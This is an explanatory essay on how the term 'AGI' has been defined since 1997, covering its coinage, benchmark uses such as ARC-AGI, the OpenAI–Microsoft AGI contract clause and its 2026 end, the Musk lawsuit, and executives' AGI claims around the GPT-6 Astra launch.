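# How the term "AGI" came to mean different things in business and in benchmarks such as ARC-AGI

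## What did "AGI" mean when researchers first used it?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that is as broadly capable as a human being, but people disagree about what the term means beyond that. Companies use it in contracts, fundraising and product announcements to mark a business milestone. Researchers who use benchmarks treat it as a target and track it by scores on a defined test, such as ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that the computer scientist François Chollet began in 2019.

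The founders of AI research set out in the 1950s to build machines that think, learn and reason as people do. The term "artificial intelligence" dates from that period, but the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about war. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) mistakenly dates the longer phrase to the 1950s. The business and benchmark uses of the term came after 1997.

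### Gubrud's definition, 1997

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating factories would let rival states multiply their arsenals within days, so that each side would feel pressed to strike first. He argued that advanced AI could create much the same danger even if the nanotechnology never worked. Human limits had set the pace of the Cold War arms race, because people tire, go home at night, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. A general replacement for the human brain would remove those limits.

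Gubrud defined AGI as systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. They would be able to learn general knowledge and reason from it, and people could use them in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise take a human intelligence. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. He cared about whether a system could take over the work. It did not have to copy the brain, be "conscious" or have any ability that its job did not call for. He also expected real systems to resemble people only roughly, and to pass human level by unusual routes instead of stopping there.

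Gubrud's definition would still work, except for its reference to the brain. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that today's language models succeed without learning the way humans do, so a definition of AGI doesn't need to mention brain-like processes.

### A title for a book, 2001–2002

AI researchers did not notice Gubrud's paper. A few years later, some of them came up with the same term, "artificial general intelligence," while trying to name a book.

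Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on machines with broad abilities, at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), Goertzel recalls that he thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he says he also disliked it because he was applying machine learning to genomics data, which was real AI too, but of a different kind.

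The term "AGI" distinguished general systems from narrow AI, meaning systems built for one sort of task, which made up most of the field by 2000. Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who took part in the email discussion, explains the difference on Intel's podcast *InTechnology*. He uses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s, as an example. Deep Blue could not play checkers, and Voss says the intelligence in its chess belonged to the engineers who had worked out how to make a computer play.

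The futurist Ray Kurzweil already called the broader aim "strong AI". Goertzel and Pennachin rejected that term because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, even though Deep Blue was strong at chess. They also objected that philosophers already used it for the thesis, discussed by John Searle, that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The group considered "broad", "wide" and "general" AI. Pei Wang, another contributor, preferred "general artificial intelligence", which follows Chinese word order. The group chose "artificial general intelligence" partly because psychologists already used "general intelligence", or the g factor, for what IQ tests are supposed to measure.

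It is a little uncertain who proposed the term. In his 2011 account, Goertzel credits Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, but in the interview he says it was either Legg or Voss. Voss remembers the three of them deciding together, while Legg remembers suggesting it himself. None of them knew of Gubrud, who pointed out some years later that he had used the term first. The accounts agree on the occasion and the purpose, which matter more here.

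In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg says he meant the term as a name for a field of study. People online then began asking when AGI would arrive, and the word came to mean a category of machine. That meaning needed a definition, which nobody had supplied, and Legg now says that perhaps he should have. A field can do without a sharp boundary (biologists have never agreed on a definition of life), but a predicted arrival date for AGI is meaningless unless someone has defined what counts as AGI.

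Goertzel saw problems with the term "AGI" itself. He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, and that "intelligence" is so poorly defined that Legg and a co-author had collected more than seventy definitions of it.

Early researchers also emphasized different things. Gubrud had defined AGI by the work it could take over. Voss focused on learning and described a system that, whatever it knew at the start, could become a scientist, a doctor or a call-centre operator by studying, much as a person does. Later definitions differ in the same way. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI by its ability to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Chollet looks at how efficiently a system learns new skills.

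### What the agreed wording leaves open

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry's claims, wrote the closest thing to a definition that the pioneers share. In May 2023, after conversations with Goertzel and Legg, he defined AGI as any flexible and general intelligence whose "resourcefulness and reliability" are "comparable to (or beyond)" those of people. Marcus reports in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* that Goertzel and Legg both approved this definition and that Voss was also content with it. He considers the meaning of AGI "reasonably clear".

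The definition is clear enough to exclude Deep Blue, but it settles much less in closer cases, partly because it doesn't specify which humans are the standard. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, note that a comparison with "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average, or even humanity as a whole. Legg uses the typical person, so his minimal AGI can do "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He argues that a machine that met a lower bar would fail at things anyone would expect of a person, while many people would fail to meet a much higher one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sets a much higher bar in *AGI* (2025), a short overview of definitions. For the purposes of that overview, the term means AI that works at an expert level, including on complex projects that last for months.

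The range of tasks that AGI must handle is just as loosely defined. Legg would not call a system AGI if it failed at any ordinary cognitive task, whereas METR requires only that it can do the vast majority of non-physical work. Excelling at a few tasks is not enough. As Fletcher and Khan note, Google's search engine has been better than any individual human at recalling facts for at least a decade, and no one has called it AGI.

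Definitions of AGI also differ on whether physical work counts. Gubrud's mines and airplanes suggest that it does. So does a 1970 forecast by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, recalled in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis included competent cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen among their example tests. METR leaves physical work out. Science News describes the change as a retreat, with most of the field narrowing its definitions after robotics fell behind computing. That is probably part of the reason, but there is also a principled argument for excluding physical ability. Voss cites Helen Keller, whose senses were very limited, and Stephen Hawking, who could barely move; both were obviously intelligent. He also admits that doing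 without robotics makes his own work easier.

Reliability is the condition people forget most easily, but Marcus insists on it. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, he contrasts his wording with a lower bar, "beats most (untrained) humans most of the time", and calls his own subtly but importantly more ambitious. Still, "comparable to human" doesn't specify an error rate, and human reliability varies with the job. An error rate of one in a hundred is acceptable for a translator's sentences but not for a pilot's landings.

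### Definitions, tests and indicators

An operational definition of AGI specifies an observation that would settle whether a machine has it. For example, the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, says that AGI has arrived when a machine can walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Anyone can check the result, but engineers might build a machine that passes by making coffee in any kitchen and does nothing else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, distinguished the concept of AGI from tests for it early on. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) first describes general intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to achieve goals in many different areas without wasting resources, and then offers several possible operational definitions.

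Legg's proposal is meant to avoid the coffee-machine problem. The system would first have to pass every one of a large set of tasks on which testers know how people typically perform. If it did, a team with access to its inner workings would have a month or two to look for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. The second stage has no fixed list of tasks, so developers cannot prepare for each one in advance. The result would still depend on the team's skill and on its members agreeing about what people can typically do.

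A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a hundred arithmetic problems worth one point each. Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems and track progress until they reach saturation, when the best systems score so close to the maximum that researchers can no longer tell from the scores which is better. If one system gets 98 of the hundred problems right and another gets 99, the difference may be due to a misprint, even if one of the two is much better at mathematics.

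In a survey for the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel concluded that measures of partial progress toward AGI are more controversial than tests for finished, human-level AGI, which may be fairly simple to state. One such test would be whether a robot can graduate from university.

Part of the reason is that a score can come close to defining the thing people care about, or it can be only an indicator of it. For example, a thermometer reading of 39 degrees comes close to defining fever, since fever is a raised body temperature. The same reading is only an indicator of infection, because some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes. A pill can lower the temperature without affecting the infection.

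Exams are indicators too. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can usually do many things the exam didn't test, because those abilities tend to come together in people, but they may not in machines. David Rein of METR told Science News that passing the bar exam or the medical boards guarantees little about expert-level work in messy real conditions. Fletcher and Khan therefore treat benchmark results as probably necessary for a claim of AGI, but not sufficient. An operational definition is a stronger commitment than using a test as an indicator, because anyone who adopts one agrees to accept the test's result even if it looks wrong.

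### How the word can shift

A term with this history can change its meaning in three ways, and each leaves different traces.

The meaning of "AGI" can change when someone rewords the definition. Gubrud's "any phase of industrial or military operations" and METR's "non-physical work" describe different machines, so a system that fails under the older wording may qualify under the newer one without having improved. Comparing the two texts is enough to detect this kind of change.

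People can also keep the definition of AGI and replace the test. The makers of ARC-AGI do this whenever AI has mastered a version of their benchmark. Critics call this moving the goalposts, or changing the standard for success after someone has met it. The criticism is fair if the makers had promised that any system passing the old test would be AGI. But if they offered the test only as an indicator, it is routine to replace it once it no longer distinguishes between systems.

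Finally, people can use the word without any test for it. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era". *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?"), an article in the Chinese outlet Huxiu, reports that a journalist asked whether he was formally announcing that the company had achieved AGI. Brockman answered that the term was now more of a mission-level, spiritual concept. No score could confirm or refute a claim that AGI exists if the word is used that way. Marcus had complained about this well before then, writing that some people shift their goalposts and others avoid putting any up.

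## How did "AGI" become a term in a business contract?

Until April 2026, OpenAI had reason to use the term "AGI" more carefully than Brockman did that September. Its agreements with Microsoft, which has invested about $13 billion in the company since 2019, tied licences and payments to the achievement of AGI. These terms, which became known as the AGI clause, were initially based on a definition that OpenAI had written for another purpose.

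### The Charter's definition, taken apart

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone applying this definition has to interpret each part of it, including "highly autonomous" and "most economically valuable work".

"Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person at every step, such as a chatbot that drafts a lease when a lawyer asks and then waits for corrections. OpenAI did not say whether a system must be able to work alone for an hour, a year, or some other length of time.

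To "outperform humans", a system must do better than people, whereas Marcus's later wording requires only reliability comparable to a person's. It's also unclear whether performance means quality, speed or cost. If a system writes slightly worse reports than an analyst at a hundredth of the price, an employer may consider that outperforming the analyst, even if nobody else does.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but it could mean half of workers or half of wages. In an economy of six clerks who earn $40,000 each and four surgeons who earn $300,000 each, a system that outperforms only the clerks has outperformed 60 percent of the workers, but those workers earn about 17 percent of all wages.

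"Economically valuable work" is work that someone pays for. It includes physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, but not looking after one's own children. The category also changes as machines improve. Once software does a task for almost nothing, the task may stop counting for much in the economy, and people move to work that software does badly. A system could therefore outperform humans at most of the paid work of 2018 but not at most of the paid work of the year it arrives.

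People who restate the Charter's definition tend to change it. In a court filing against Elon Musk, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as "highly advanced" systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and can outperform them at most economically valuable work, which omits the requirement that the systems be autonomous. Fortune (2025) gave OpenAI's public definition as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, which leaves out manual work and requires only that the system match humans, not outperform them. A system that only matched people at desk work would therefore meet Fortune's version but not the Charter's.

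This looseness does little harm in a mission statement. OpenAI did make one promise that depended on the term, which was to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and said it would work out the specifics case by case. A commercial contract needs a more precise definition because the other party can sue.

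### "Pre-AGI" technology, 2019–2020

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and soon found that it needed far more money than donors would give. According to its court filing, its leaders estimated in 2018 that developing AGI would take $10 billion. They set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary, in which investors could earn returns up to a fixed limit and the nonprofit would receive anything above it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

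*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2019 announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal excluded AGI itself. In 2020 Microsoft obtained exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI said that this licence would expire once it achieved AGI (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI's board would decide whether it had, according to The Decoder, an AI news site.

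The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* recounts that OpenAI insisted on this limit. Its founders worried about who would control AGI. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told Musk in 2017 that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and the company promised in its Charter not to let AGI "unduly concentrate power". Giving one large company an exclusive licence to AGI would have been hard to reconcile with those aims. The clause therefore began as a safeguard for the mission, though it also let OpenAI's board end its biggest investor's rights on its own judgement.

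### The $100 billion threshold, 2023

Microsoft committed another $10 billion in 2023 under a new agreement that the companies never published. In December 2024, the news site The Information described the agreement from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to that report, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could earn about $100 billion, the total profit that its first investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to.

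Many people took this to mean that the two companies had defined AGI as $100 billion in profit. According to a second report in The Decoder, a system would need to meet the profit threshold in addition to the older requirement of outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work.

The figure fits the cap on investors' returns. Profits beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit, so the threshold put AGI at about the point where the early investors could expect everything OpenAI owed them. GeekWire, a technology news site that covered the later trial, reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a similar amount, a return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested. A footnote added a 20 percent annual increase from 2025, which would double the return in about four years. If the contract's threshold followed the same schedule, the profits required for AGI rose by 20 percent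 each year, even if the technology didn't change.

Profit is a poor test of intelligence because it also depends on competition. A mediocre system whose customers have no alternative can earn more than a brilliant one with three equally good competitors. The test also required judgment, because the wording referred to the *ability* to generate profits, and someone would have had to assess a forecast. The threshold pushed the event far into the future, since at the time of the report OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

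### From an expert panel to fixed dates, 2025–2026

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, and Microsoft could block it. According to The Decoder, Microsoft withheld its approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. OODA Loop, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI, which alone could declare AGI, would do so prematurely.

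The two companies compromised on October 28, 2025. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) separated rights that it had previously bundled together:

- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI.
- Its rights to research, meaning confidential methods for developing models, would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.
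- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including its cloud service's exclusivity in selling access to the models, would last until AGI.

OpenAI named no panel members and published no criteria. The Decoder noted in an article on the deal that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August.

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, a rival of Microsoft in cloud computing. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same". Neither company disclosed the definition. It seems unlikely to have been word for word the one reported in 2024, because the 2025 restructuring had removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, so there was no longer a maximum profit to which Microsoft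 was entitled.

Two months later the companies dropped the arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that it would keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue until the end of 2030, or until the payments reach a total cap. The payments are now "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The word AGI does not appear in the announcement. Willison, Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) and Field, in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, all took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause had ended. Brockman has since said that the term no longer triggers a contract.

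| Terms | Who decides | On what evidence | What OpenAI gains or loses | What Microsoft gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 licences | OpenAI's board | The board's own judgement; no public test | Gains $1 billion and keeps AGI out of the deal | Gains exclusive rights, but loses them at AGI |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | OpenAI | Superiority at most valuable work, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Gains $10 billion, but can hardly declare AGI early | Gains protection until its full return is in prospect |
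| October 2025 | OpenAI declares; a panel verifies | Undisclosed | Gains its restructuring; loses the sole say over AGI | Gains model rights through 2032 even after AGI; exclusivity and income can still end early |
| February 2026 | As in October 2025 | As in October 2025 | Gains Microsoft's public acceptance of the Amazon partnership | Keeps its exclusive licence and its revenue share |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None needed | Gains a cap on payments and the right to sell on any cloud; can no longer end payments by declaring AGI | Gains payments that AGI cannot stop and ends its own payments to OpenAI; loses exclusivity and any income above the cap |

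### One system under each set of terms

Suppose OpenAI builds a system that does most office work better than people, without supervision, but cannot repair a pipe or lift a patient. The system brings in $50 billion in revenue in its first year, of which $20 billion is profit.

Under the 2019–2020 terms, whether a system that can do only office work counts as AGI depends on whether office work makes up "most economically valuable work". It might when measured by wages in a rich country, but it probably doesn't when measured by hours worked across the world. OpenAI's board could defend either answer, and if it decided that the system was AGI, Microsoft would have no right to it.

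The claim that a system earning $20 billion a year is AGI is much harder to defend under the 2023 terms, because $20 billion is a fifth of the threshold. OpenAI could still argue that the system is *able* to generate $100 billion over five years. Microsoft could reply that competitors would force prices down long before then.

In October 2025 or February 2026, the case would go to the panel, and nobody outside the companies could predict the result without knowing the criteria. Ars Technica puts OpenAI's revenue share at 20 percent, so on another year's revenue of $50 billion, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $10 billion if the panel decided the system was not AGI and nothing if it decided it was. Microsoft could keep using the system through 2032 either way.

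Since April 2026, OpenAI has owed the $10 billion whether or not anyone calls the system AGI, unless OpenAI has reached the cap or 2030 has passed.

### Why the vagueness was worth money

The contract was vague about what counted as AGI, which gave OpenAI more to bargain with than an exact test would have. Microsoft had to allow for the possibility that OpenAI would declare AGI wrongly, in Microsoft's view, and that the two companies would then spend years in court over what the word meant. With an exact test, OpenAI could not have credibly threatened to declare AGI if both companies could see that no existing system passed.

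A rough calculation shows how much such a risk can matter. The April 2026 cap on OpenAI's payments is $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026). If Microsoft had seen a one-in-ten chance that a declaration would stand and eliminate $38 billion in payments, removing that risk would have been worth up to $3.8 billion to the company, even if its executives were sure that the system wasn't AGI. The licence also mattered. Nadella testified in 2026 that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he had wanted to secure access to the intellectual property.

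OpenAI could not be sure of winning such a dispute either, and Microsoft also had leverage because it could veto the restructuring. The panel ended OpenAI's sole control but did not make the question any clearer. In Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, the journalist Alex Heath wrote that it had "seemed like a recipe for a nasty lawsuit".

With a fixed date, no panel has to decide whether AGI has been reached. By 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Reuters noted that a cap on payments could make it more attractive to investors, who would otherwise have had to guess when a large expense would end. OpenAI also wanted to sell through Amazon and Google. Heath concluded that access to more computing power clearly mattered more to OpenAI than whatever AGI meant. Microsoft had become less dependent on one supplier. Analysts quoted in *Microsoft, OpenAI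 Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) thought the change would help Microsoft with regulators worried about lock-in, and noted that it was by then also working with OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

The new payment terms are worse for OpenAI if AGI comes before 2030 and better if it comes late, because under the old terms OpenAI would have kept paying until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI's acceptance of the new terms is only weak evidence that it did not expect a verified declaration soon, because it gave up the clause as part of a package that included its freedom to use other cloud providers.

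### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, was the only person to ask a court to apply the clause, though he was not a party to it. His 2024 complaint, which Reason published, alleged that OpenAI's model GPT-4 "is an AGI algorithm" and therefore fell outside Microsoft's 2020 licence. His main evidence was a statement by Microsoft researchers that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The words in brackets weaken his argument, because the licence was to expire when OpenAI achieved AGI, and calling GPT-4 incomplete suggests that it hadn't.

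Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reported that Musk asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence". Freethink doubted that a judge or jury would know how to decide this. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had any reason to help, because Microsoft wanted to keep its rights to GPT-4 and OpenAI was being paid for them.

The two sides also used different definitions of AGI. In his later federal complaint, Musk described it as "a machine having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". This definition does not require autonomy, superiority to humans or economic value, so GPT-4 has a fair chance of meeting it. OpenAI replied with its own, more demanding definition and wrote that people had hailed GPT-4 as a breakthrough "on the path to AGI", which implies that GPT-4 was not yet AGI.

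Jury selection in the federal case began in Oakland on April 27, 2026, the day Microsoft and OpenAI announced the terms that ended the clause. By then the dispute was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* reports that the jury heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days and found that Musk had waited too long to bring his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed along with them. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

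The court therefore never ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI or on which definition was right. The trial brought out financial evidence, including Microsoft's $92 billion projection. Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported. An appeal would first have to address the filing deadline.

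## How do companies use "AGI" when they present products?

A company can use "AGI" in a product launch without settling what it means, but a contract that mentions AGI eventually needs someone to decide. Since 2023, OpenAI's executives have promised AGI in an essay, avoided the word for a year and then brought it back at a press briefing. None of this changed what the company owes its partners.

### Promises and levels, 2023–2024

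In early 2023 OpenAI wrote that AGI could "elevate humanity" and "give everyone incredible new capabilities". By late 2024 Altman expected AGI to arrive sooner than most people thought and to "matter much less". Heath's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* compares the two statements, and its title suggests that Altman had begun to use the term for a less capable system. Altman may instead have had the same system in mind as before but now expected society to absorb it slowly. Without a fixed definition of AGI, readers can't tell which explanation is right.

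OpenAI did have a more detailed scheme by then. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff a scale with five levels:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
3. Agents, which can act on a user's behalf for several days.
4. Innovators, which can help to invent things.
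5. Organisations, which can do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI placed itself on the first level and close to the second. The scale let the company report progress without declaring AGI, and its steps are easier to picture than "most economically valuable work". But it has no pass marks, and it assumes that abilities arrive in a fixed order. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did not follow that order. OpenAI reported in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, down from the previous best bound of 240. That looks like level 4, yet the same model scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows that a level 3 agent should be able to handle.

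### The retreat from the word, 2025

In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) contrasts this with his statement to CNBC in August that AGI was "not a super useful term". CNBC had asked him about OpenAI's newly released GPT-5. According to Newsio (2025), which reposted the CNBC story, he thought rapid progress was making the concept harder to define.

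Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing About ‘AGI’?* collected remarks from other executives who were also distancing themselves from the term. Marc Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce, called AGI marketing "hypnosis" and was "extremely suspect" of people who promoted it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had "always disliked" the term, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, called it "outdated". Nadella did not expect anyone to reach AGI as Microsoft's contract defined it "anytime soon", and he dismissed any company's claim that it had reached AGI as "benchmark hacking".

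Gizmodo's explanation was that large language models could not reach AGI and that the industry had begun to notice. That doesn't fit Dario Amodei, who had objected to the term earlier, and not out of pessimism. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* called the term imprecise and overhyped, but predicted that something at least as strong might exist as early as 2026. Nadella had a commercial reason to set a high bar because of the AGI clause. On the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in early 2025, he proposed a different measure of success, a world economy growing by 10 percent a year, which no laboratory could meet just by announcing it.

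Some of the replacement terms were clearer than "AGI". Amodei used "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote employee would, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. This description is specific enough for people to debate whether a given model meets it.

"Superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability, does less to clarify what companies are claiming. Meta named its new research division after it in 2025, and Altman said in 2026 that people at OpenAI talk about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" more than about whether they have reached AGI. A company that aims for superintelligence has a harder goal than AGI, but it no longer has to say whether it has reached AGI. Altman also used "singularity", an older word for the point at which technological change becomes too fast for people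 to follow. Like "AGI", the term is loosely defined, but its implications are larger. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We’re in the ‘AGI Era’ With Release of GPT-6 Astra* quotes him saying in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity".

### September 2026

A few days before OpenAI released Astra, Altman was still calling AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. He said that declaring AGI achieved would have no significance. In the same conversation, he said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least".

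Brockman presented GPT-6 Astra to reporters on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He closed the briefing with a welcome to the AGI era. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a fuller account by Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

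*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman thought computer use might mark the start of the AGI era. Astra can operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person does, so it can fill in forms or work through spreadsheets without a special connection to each program. But Brockman did not say how well a model must do this to count as AGI, and Anthropic had offered a trial version of the same feature in 2024.

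Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Nvidia gains if people believe this. It has invested in OpenAI, and Brockman calls it OpenAI's preferred supplier of computing power. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 graphics processors, the chips Nvidia is known for. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says Marcus replied within hours. He objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

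Huang had been more careful two years earlier. TechCrunch reported in March 2024 that he would predict AGI within five years only if the questioner first defined the term, for example as software doing slightly better than most people on a set of tests. He suggested a bar exam and tests of logic and economics. These might measure general intelligence poorly, but anyone could have checked the results.

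OpenAI's staff may not have agreed with one another either. On September 6, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* ("OpenAI says it will achieve AGI by the end of the year") reported that OpenAI executives estimated the company was 80 percent of the way to AGI and expected to have an internal AGI system before the end of 2026. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with the company already being in the AGI era, unless that era can begin before AGI is achieved.

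No systematic study seems to exist of how often or when companies use "AGI", but OpenAI's posts from that week allow a small comparison. The launch post uses the term only in the name ARC-AGI. The term does not appear in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief financial officer described Astra's place in the business, or in *GPT‑6 Astra: The next generation in intelligence for work*, which OpenAI addressed to business customers a week after the launch. Brockman used the term when speaking to journalists, while the people selling the product wrote about forms, spreadsheets and cost per task.

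### What such a statement commits the speaker to

Brockman made several claims of very different strength, but the news coverage did not distinguish between them. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) even summarised him as saying that Astra "qualifies as AGI". His most direct statement, which the newsletter Tech Trenches quotes, was "for me personally, I do think we're there". He made the claim that is easiest to check before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

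| Brockman's statement | What it asserts | What would show it to be wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Welcome to the AGI era" | Nothing; it is a greeting | Nothing | Axios |
| It is "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era has begun | That a sensible person could feel this way | Proof that no sensible person could | Siegler |
| In a few years, people may date AGI to "about this model" | A guess about later opinion | Later agreement on a very different date | Gizmodo |
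| "For me personally, I do think we're there" | That AGI exists, in his sense of the word | Nothing, until he gives that sense | Tech Trenches |
| The previous model, Astra or the next one will "cross most people's AGI threshold" | That most people's standards are about this high | A survey of people's standards, followed by tests of the models | Stratechery |

Outsiders could test only the last of these in the near future. It is about what people mean by AGI, so OpenAI could be right about it even if most people's standard for AGI were too low.

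People who make claims like these can gain credit if they are right and lose little if they are wrong. If historians settle on September 2026, Brockman will have been the first to say so, and if they don't, he can point out that he said "might". Huang's three-word claim has no hedge, but it is no easier to refute because he can reply that he meant something else by AGI.

Forrester, a market research firm, based its claim about AGI on a stated definition. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with humans and machines, and building tools. It forecast that a first, merely "competent" stage would arrive between 2026 and 2030. After Astra's release, it announced that this stage had arrived. Its evidence was that Astra had written its own software libraries while playing the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and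 had learned from its mistakes within a session, though Astra retained none of that learning afterwards.

Because Forrester published its criteria, readers can find the weak points in its argument. Forrester itself says Astra is only just over the threshold on two of the three abilities, with collaboration "the thin leg", so it isn't obvious that the model meets a definition that lists all three. The "competent" stage also requires a system to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that mentions autonomy and many domains. Forrester also has a commercial interest, and it ends by inviting clients to book a session with its analysts. Stating a criterion doesn't make a claim that AGI has arrived true or disinterested, but it lets critics discuss what the machine can do instead of guessing what the speaker meant.

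OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and its need to raise money help explain when it uses the word. While the AGI clause was in force, a public claim about AGI by OpenAI's president could have started a dispute with Microsoft. Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the end of that arrangement and Brockman's welcome, but notes that the order of events doesn't prove a motive. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to go on raising money. Fundraising can't be the whole explanation, because Altman was calling the word irrelevant in the same weeks that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

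Gizmodo suggests instead that Altman played the term down when competitors were ahead and that OpenAI found it useful again once it had a strong model of its own. The first claim is doubtful, because Altman was answering a question about OpenAI's own new model when he called the term not very useful in August 2025. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI lost nothing by avoiding the term when people were asking whether GPT-5 qualified as AGI, or by using it once no contract depended on it.

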